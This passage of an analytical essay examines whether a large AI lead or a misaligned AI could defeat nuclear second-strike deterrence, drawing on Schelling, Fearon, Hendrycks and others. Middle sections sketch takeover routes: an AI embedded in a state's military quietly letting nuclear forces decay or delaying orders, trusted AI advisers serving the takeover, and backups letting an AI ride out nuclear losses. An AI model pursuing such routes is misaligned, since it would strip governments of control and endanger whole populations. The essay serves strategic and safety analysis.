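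The boundary is less clear than these examples suggest. A country that suddenly lost its electricity and water might face mass death, and its leaders could decide that this justified a nuclear response. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on how a large AI lead might defeat deterrence, notes that it is also very hard to predict which demands would provoke one, because a leader's decision to escalate can depend on domestic politics, fear for the regime or personal honour.

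The leading country could still gain a great deal without crossing that boundary. Goldstein and Salib expect it to win almost any proxy war it chose to fight. They think that if China had the lead, the United States could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea, though it could still deter an invasion of its own territory.

The leading country could also advance in steps too small to justify a nuclear war. Schelling illustrated these "salami tactics" with a child who is told not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with both feet in the water, then stands up, then wades, and soon the parents are calling out not to swim out of sight. Every commitment has a threshold below which it doesn't apply, and that threshold is usually unclear. No government starts a war because a few drunken soldiers wandered over the border. An intruder who starts below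 the threshold and goes a little further each time may never make the sudden move that would provoke a response.

Richard Maass's *Salami Tactics* (2021) develops this into a theory of when states use the method. The aggressor changes the situation without asking, and the defender must then either accept the loss or start a fight to reverse it. Maass cites research finding that, since the First World War, states have gained territory this way about nine times as often as by threats. The tactic is most attractive when retaliation would be damaging, the step is easy to take and hard to reverse, the rival has little fear of further steps, and the aggressor expects more gains to follow.

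An AI-led state would meet most of these conditions. Its army could inflict heavy losses on a rival that retaliated, and its machines could easily occupy or disable things while the government denied responsibility. But it would struggle to calm its rival's fears. A country whose factories double every year can't easily persuade anyone that its ambitions are limited, and a frightened rival may treat a small trespass as the first of many. Schelling thought the Soviet Union misjudged American patience in this way over Cuba. He suggested that a defender who cannot define every commitment exactly might benefit from a reputation for sometimes reacting unreasonably. That policy is dangerous for a nuclear state, but it would leave the AI-led state unsure whether its next small step was safe.

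The political scientist James Fearon has modelled a similar process, in which one state repeatedly proposes a new division of territory and the other must accept it or fight. One side's holdings shrink through a series of small concessions. A state's chance of winning a war depends on how much it holds, so each concession weakens it for the next round. The ability to launch a second strike partly breaks this cycle, because a country that has made ten concessions can still destroy the attacker's cities, provided that it has not given up its arsenal or the bases and factories that maintain it.

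*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* nevertheless predicts that a country like Russia, with almost no ability to compete in AI, would eventually lose. Its economy would become so obsolete that the country would be vulnerable to political collapse, as the Soviet Union was. The Soviet comparison supports only part of this argument, because the Soviet state collapsed but its arsenal passed to Russia, which has used it to deter the United States ever since.

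An AI with subnuclear dominance would therefore still lack decisive military power, because some opponents could resist it successfully. It could strip them of allies, trade and influence, but it would need a strategic monopoly to conquer them.

### A misaligned AI inside the country

Deterrence is much less effective against an AI that already runs much of the country it is taking over. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that governments could not remove AI from their forces without being outmatched by rivals that kept it. Switching it off would also become more disruptive as people came to depend on it for their livelihoods.

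A president who wanted to use nuclear weapons against such a system would struggle to choose a target. The system might run in hundreds of data centres at home and abroad, some near cities, and the same computers might keep hospitals and food suppliers working. If the president knew which building to destroy, cutting its power or dropping an ordinary bomb would be enough. A country that depended on the system too much to switch it off would be harmed even more by a nuclear attack than by losing the system.

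Deterrence also works only against an opponent with something to lose. A commenter on *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argued that an AI might accept the destruction of 99% of its side, because it could restore lost copies from backups and rebuild from the remaining 1%. This seems plausible only once machines can run mines, power stations and chip factories without people. Before then, a nuclear war might leave the backups intact but destroy the industry needed to run them.

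It is also hard to say when a leader should act. In Schelling's examples, an outsider trespasses and the defender decides whether to object. In a gradual takeover, the government signs each contract itself, so there may be no trespass. No president could credibly threaten nuclear war over the purchase of a logistics system. By the time leaders wanted their powers back, deterrence would no longer be enough. They would have to compel the AI to give up control, which would require setting a deadline, defining what counted as giving up control, and being ready to carry out the threat against their own country.

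Much would then depend on who was advising the leaders. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* predicts that leaders with their own AI advisers would resist most manipulation by a foreign AI, because they would trust those advisers more and because the truth is easier to argue for. That is reasonable to hope for in a contest between two states, but not if the trusted adviser is itself part of the takeover. The experiments on AI advice offer little reassurance, since the people who resisted wrong advice could look at the evidence themselves.

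Foreign governments might still be able to act. Hendrycks and colleagues think that states will sabotage any rival that races for dominance or risks losing control of its AI, and that the fear of sabotage will deter such projects. They call this arrangement "mutual assured AI malfunction". States could use methods ranging from spying and covert tampering to missile strikes on data centres, which are hard to protect. This might stop a visible crash programme, but it is poorly suited to stopping a gradual takeover, because Hendrycks and colleagues want states to spare data centres that only run consumer services, and people could hand over a great deal of power to ordinary commercial AI.

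### Neutralising the weapons without launching any

Lalwani lists three ways to defeat a second strike: destroying the weapons, stopping the order from reaching them, and intercepting the missiles. An AI system could attempt all three without launch authority.

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a disarming attacker must prevent the victim from launching on warning, find and destroy every submarine and mobile launcher, destroy every silo, and intercept whatever gets through. The attacker's leaders must also overcome their reluctance to use nuclear weapons. Pimpale expects that reluctance to weaken because more accurate missiles could carry smaller warheads and kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions. A human leader could order such an attack on an AI's recommendation without breaking any pledge to keep launch decisions in human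 hands.

A purely conventional attack would be harder. Destroying a silo takes almost a direct hit, ideally with a nuclear weapon. The main difficulty with submarines and missile lorries is finding them, since they are easy to destroy once found. Operation Spider's Web showed that cheap drones can wreck nuclear-capable bombers, which are much easier to hit because they park in the open at known bases.

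Blocking the order would also be difficult, because command systems have many backups. According to *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, even assassinating many of a president's successors and shutting down the internet would probably not prevent retaliation. A more realistic aim would be to delay retaliation for minutes or hours while the attacker hunted for the remaining weapons. Goldstein and Salib note that nobody can hack the weapons directly, because they are not on a network, but hackers might reach the systems that transmit launch orders.

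These analyses all concern a foreign attacker. An AI that already managed a country's own military maintenance, supply and communications could disable its nuclear forces much more easily. It would not have to search the ocean for submarines if it planned their patrols. It could let missiles fall into disrepair, or hold up a message, without destroying anything. The literature on second strikes rarely covers this case, although it is the one a gradual takeover would produce.

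### What a 99% success rate would mean

Suppose a country has 300 nuclear launchers and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. On average, three would survive, and if the outcomes are independent, the chance that none survives is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 3 | 5% |
| 99.9% | 0.3 | 74% |
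| 99.99% | 0.03 | 97% |

An attacker who wanted to be 99% sure of destroying all 300 could afford only about one failure in 30,000 attempts.

Missile defence would help the attacker more than its success rate suggests. If each surviving launcher fired one missile and the attacker intercepted 90% of them, one launcher in a thousand would both survive and hit its target. The attacker's chance of escaping all damage would rise from 5% to 74%. But launchers often carry several warheads, and with four each, that chance would be only about 36%. Winter-Levy says that a single submarine may carry as many as 200, so even a defence that stopped 99% of them would let two through on average.

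Independence is a strong assumption because launchers of the same type share designs, bases and communications, so a method that finds one may find them all. Suppose the attacker's method had a 99% chance of working on all 300 launchers and a 1% chance of working on none. Each launcher would still face a 99% risk, but the attacker's chance of total success would be 99%, compared with 5% if the launchers' risks were independent. Shared weaknesses are one reason for states to spread their weapons among submarines, silos and lorries, since a single breakthrough is unlikely to work against all three.

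One strike can also affect the others in ways that help the defender. The first explosions would warn the remaining crews, who could hide or fire, so the attacker would have to strike everywhere almost simultaneously. No attacker could rehearse the whole operation against a real opponent. Lalwani doubts that a president would simply accept an AI system's claim to know the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon.

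How much certainty an attacker needs depends on what it can bear to lose. For an elected government, a 5% chance of escaping retaliation would be far too low to justify an attack. An AI with dispersed copies and its own factories might be willing to absorb three nuclear explosions. Deterrence is therefore weaker against such an AI than against a human government with the same weapons.

### Why second strikes might survive

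Submarines are the main reason for confidence that some nuclear weapons would survive an attack. Radar barely works through seawater, and the ocean distorts sound and masks it with background noise. Winter-Levy says that nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) stress in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that after detecting a submarine, an attacker must still confirm what it has found, track it and bring a weapon within range, and must do so for the whole fleet at nearly the same time. Underwater drones could help the attacker, but small ones have weak sensors and short endurance, and messages travel slowly and not very far under water.

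Horowitz and colleagues also doubt other scholars' claim that frequent satellite passes and long-range drones could track mobile launchers almost continuously. Such tracking depends on decoys not fooling the sensors and on satellites and data links still working, which is more likely in a surprise attack than in a war that has already begun. AI may even help the side that is hiding. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, the researcher Edward Geist thinks AI could improve deception more than detection and act as a "fog of war machine". Hendrycks and colleagues use the same phrase for a weapon that might undermine deterrence. Both could be right, because confusion protects hidden launchers but also makes it harder for leaders to know whether they are under attack.

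Defences take years to build, and rivals can watch them go up. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that the United States would need more than 1,600 interceptors in orbit to reliably stop one North Korean missile, because most of them would be over the wrong part of the world at any moment. The Trump administration optimistically estimated that its planned missile shield, the Golden Dome, would take three years. In that time a rival could build more warheads, sabotage the project, or turn to weapons that a missile shield does not stop, such as stealth bombers or bombs smuggled in beforehand. Russia has developed a nuclear-powered torpedo called Poseidon, though Horowitz and colleagues point out that it can reach only coastal targets and would take about 41 hours to travel from the Denmark Strait to New York.

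A desperate state could make its threat automatic. Goldstein and Salib suggest that more countries might build "dead hand" systems, which would fire unless someone regularly told them not to. A weaker state might also threaten to wreck the global climate by detonating a large stockpile on its own soil, which no missile defence could prevent. They call such measures extraordinarily dangerous. A dead hand with no human crew would also delegate the launch decision to a machine, so a state might preserve its deterrent only by breaking the launch pledge. If misaligned AI had already spread through its armed forces, the state would be giving that AI control over nuclear launch, the one power people had kept.

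### Why an AI lead might defeat them

Pimpale argues the opposite, mainly on grounds of cost. Second-strike capabilities have survived because disarming a rival would be too expensive, not because it is physically impossible. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender must spend ten times as much as the attacker to keep up. But if AI did most of the engineering, the leading country could build satellites, underwater drones and interceptors far more cheaply, while its rival still paid the old prices. Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s.

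Pimpale's own figures make this look optimistic. The two rocket companies whose accounts Pimpale uses spend 28–48% of their money on research and development and 21–22% on administration and sales. If AI made all of that free, manufacturing would still cost 31–51% of the original total, so the total would fall by a factor of two or three. Pimpale replies that components would also get cheaper, since some devices that sell for over $100,000 contain parts worth only a few thousand. But a tenfold cut would only bring the $10 million interceptor down to the price of the $1 million missile, and Pimpale's example of a $100,000 interceptor requires a hundredfold cut.

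If stopping one missile takes 1,600 orbital interceptors at $100,000 each, it would cost $160 million, and stopping several missiles launched together from one place would take several times as many interceptors. Pimpale imagines tens of thousands of interceptors in space, but by this estimate 30,000 could stop fewer than 20 missiles launched together. To build enough, a country would need automated factories as well as cheap engineering. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who expects robot factories to produce thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

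Submarines could become easier to detect, though nobody can predict by how much. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes a scenario in which AI is speeding up progress in undersea sensing tenfold by 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress, and the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines would be obsolete before its first patrol. The paper presents this as an illustration, not a forecast, and stresses that experts disagree about how much AI will speed up science. AI has since solved famous open problems in mathematics, but a sensor network, unlike a proof, has to be tested at sea.

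Submarines have also been vulnerable before. Winter-Levy says that from the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was at times quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. The Soviet Union also had missiles on land, so finding its submarines would not have been enough to disarm it.

Much of the disagreement is about how fast AI will advance. Winter-Levy expects countries to counter each other's advances, for example by answering new sensors with new decoys, and Lalwani accepts that very fast AI progress could change the answer. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes that nuclear weapons mostly give a country time, which is useful only if it can develop its own AI. According to the paper, China could probably keep its deterrent, Russia might slowly lose its influence, and smaller nuclear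 powers would be easiest to disarm. This ranking seems sensible, but it compares countries whose governments still control their own AI. A country that used the time to automate its forces with a misaligned system would make its deterrent less secure.

### When the losing side might use nuclear weapons first

A working deterrent can still fail if its owner decides to use it. Horowitz and colleagues argue that a large conventional advantage, such as superior swarms of autonomous weapons, could push a nuclear-armed opponent to threaten or use nuclear weapons to avoid defeat. In the 1950s the United States planned to offset the Soviet bloc's larger armies with nuclear weapons. Pakistan has indicated it might use limited nuclear strikes to end a conventional war it was losing, and analysts suspect the same of Russia. Horowitz and colleagues also cite Russian strategists who think military robots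 may eventually be about as effective in battle as nuclear weapons.

AI could also lead weaker countries to rely less on nuclear weapons. Horowitz and colleagues note that AI and robotics come mostly from commercial companies and spread quickly, so these countries might catch up. Ukraine's success with cheap drones supports this. But an AI lead that came from automated factories would be much harder to copy.

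Fear of a disarming attack could do harm long before anyone could carry one out. A government that believed its weapons were vulnerable might put them on higher alert or give field commanders authority to launch. Conventional attacks on nuclear sites would add to the danger. The Arms Control Association warns that AI-targeted strikes on such sites could provoke nuclear retaliation, and says that India struck nuclear-related infrastructure in its 2025 war with Pakistan. That war ended without nuclear use, so leaders do not always respond as theorists fear.

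*AI takeoff and nuclear war* uses Fearon's work on the causes of war to explain why a state might attack even while its second-strike capability was intact. A country about to gain overwhelming power can't credibly promise not to abuse it, because nobody could punish it for breaking the promise. The country falling behind may decide to fight while it still can. Secrecy makes this more likely, since each side may misjudge how far ahead the other is. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered such an attack in the early 1960s to cripple China's nuclear programme, but never carried it out.

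Pruet and colleagues argue that the danger depends on whether the advantage arrives suddenly. If AI improves gradually, the weaker side has little reason to attack, because it would lose more by fighting than by waiting. If a sudden advance is about to give one side decisive power, attacking first may seem less bad than waiting. Human launch authority is therefore more likely to matter in a sudden bid for dominance than in a gradual takeover. In a sudden bid, it might deter the leading state or lead to nuclear war.
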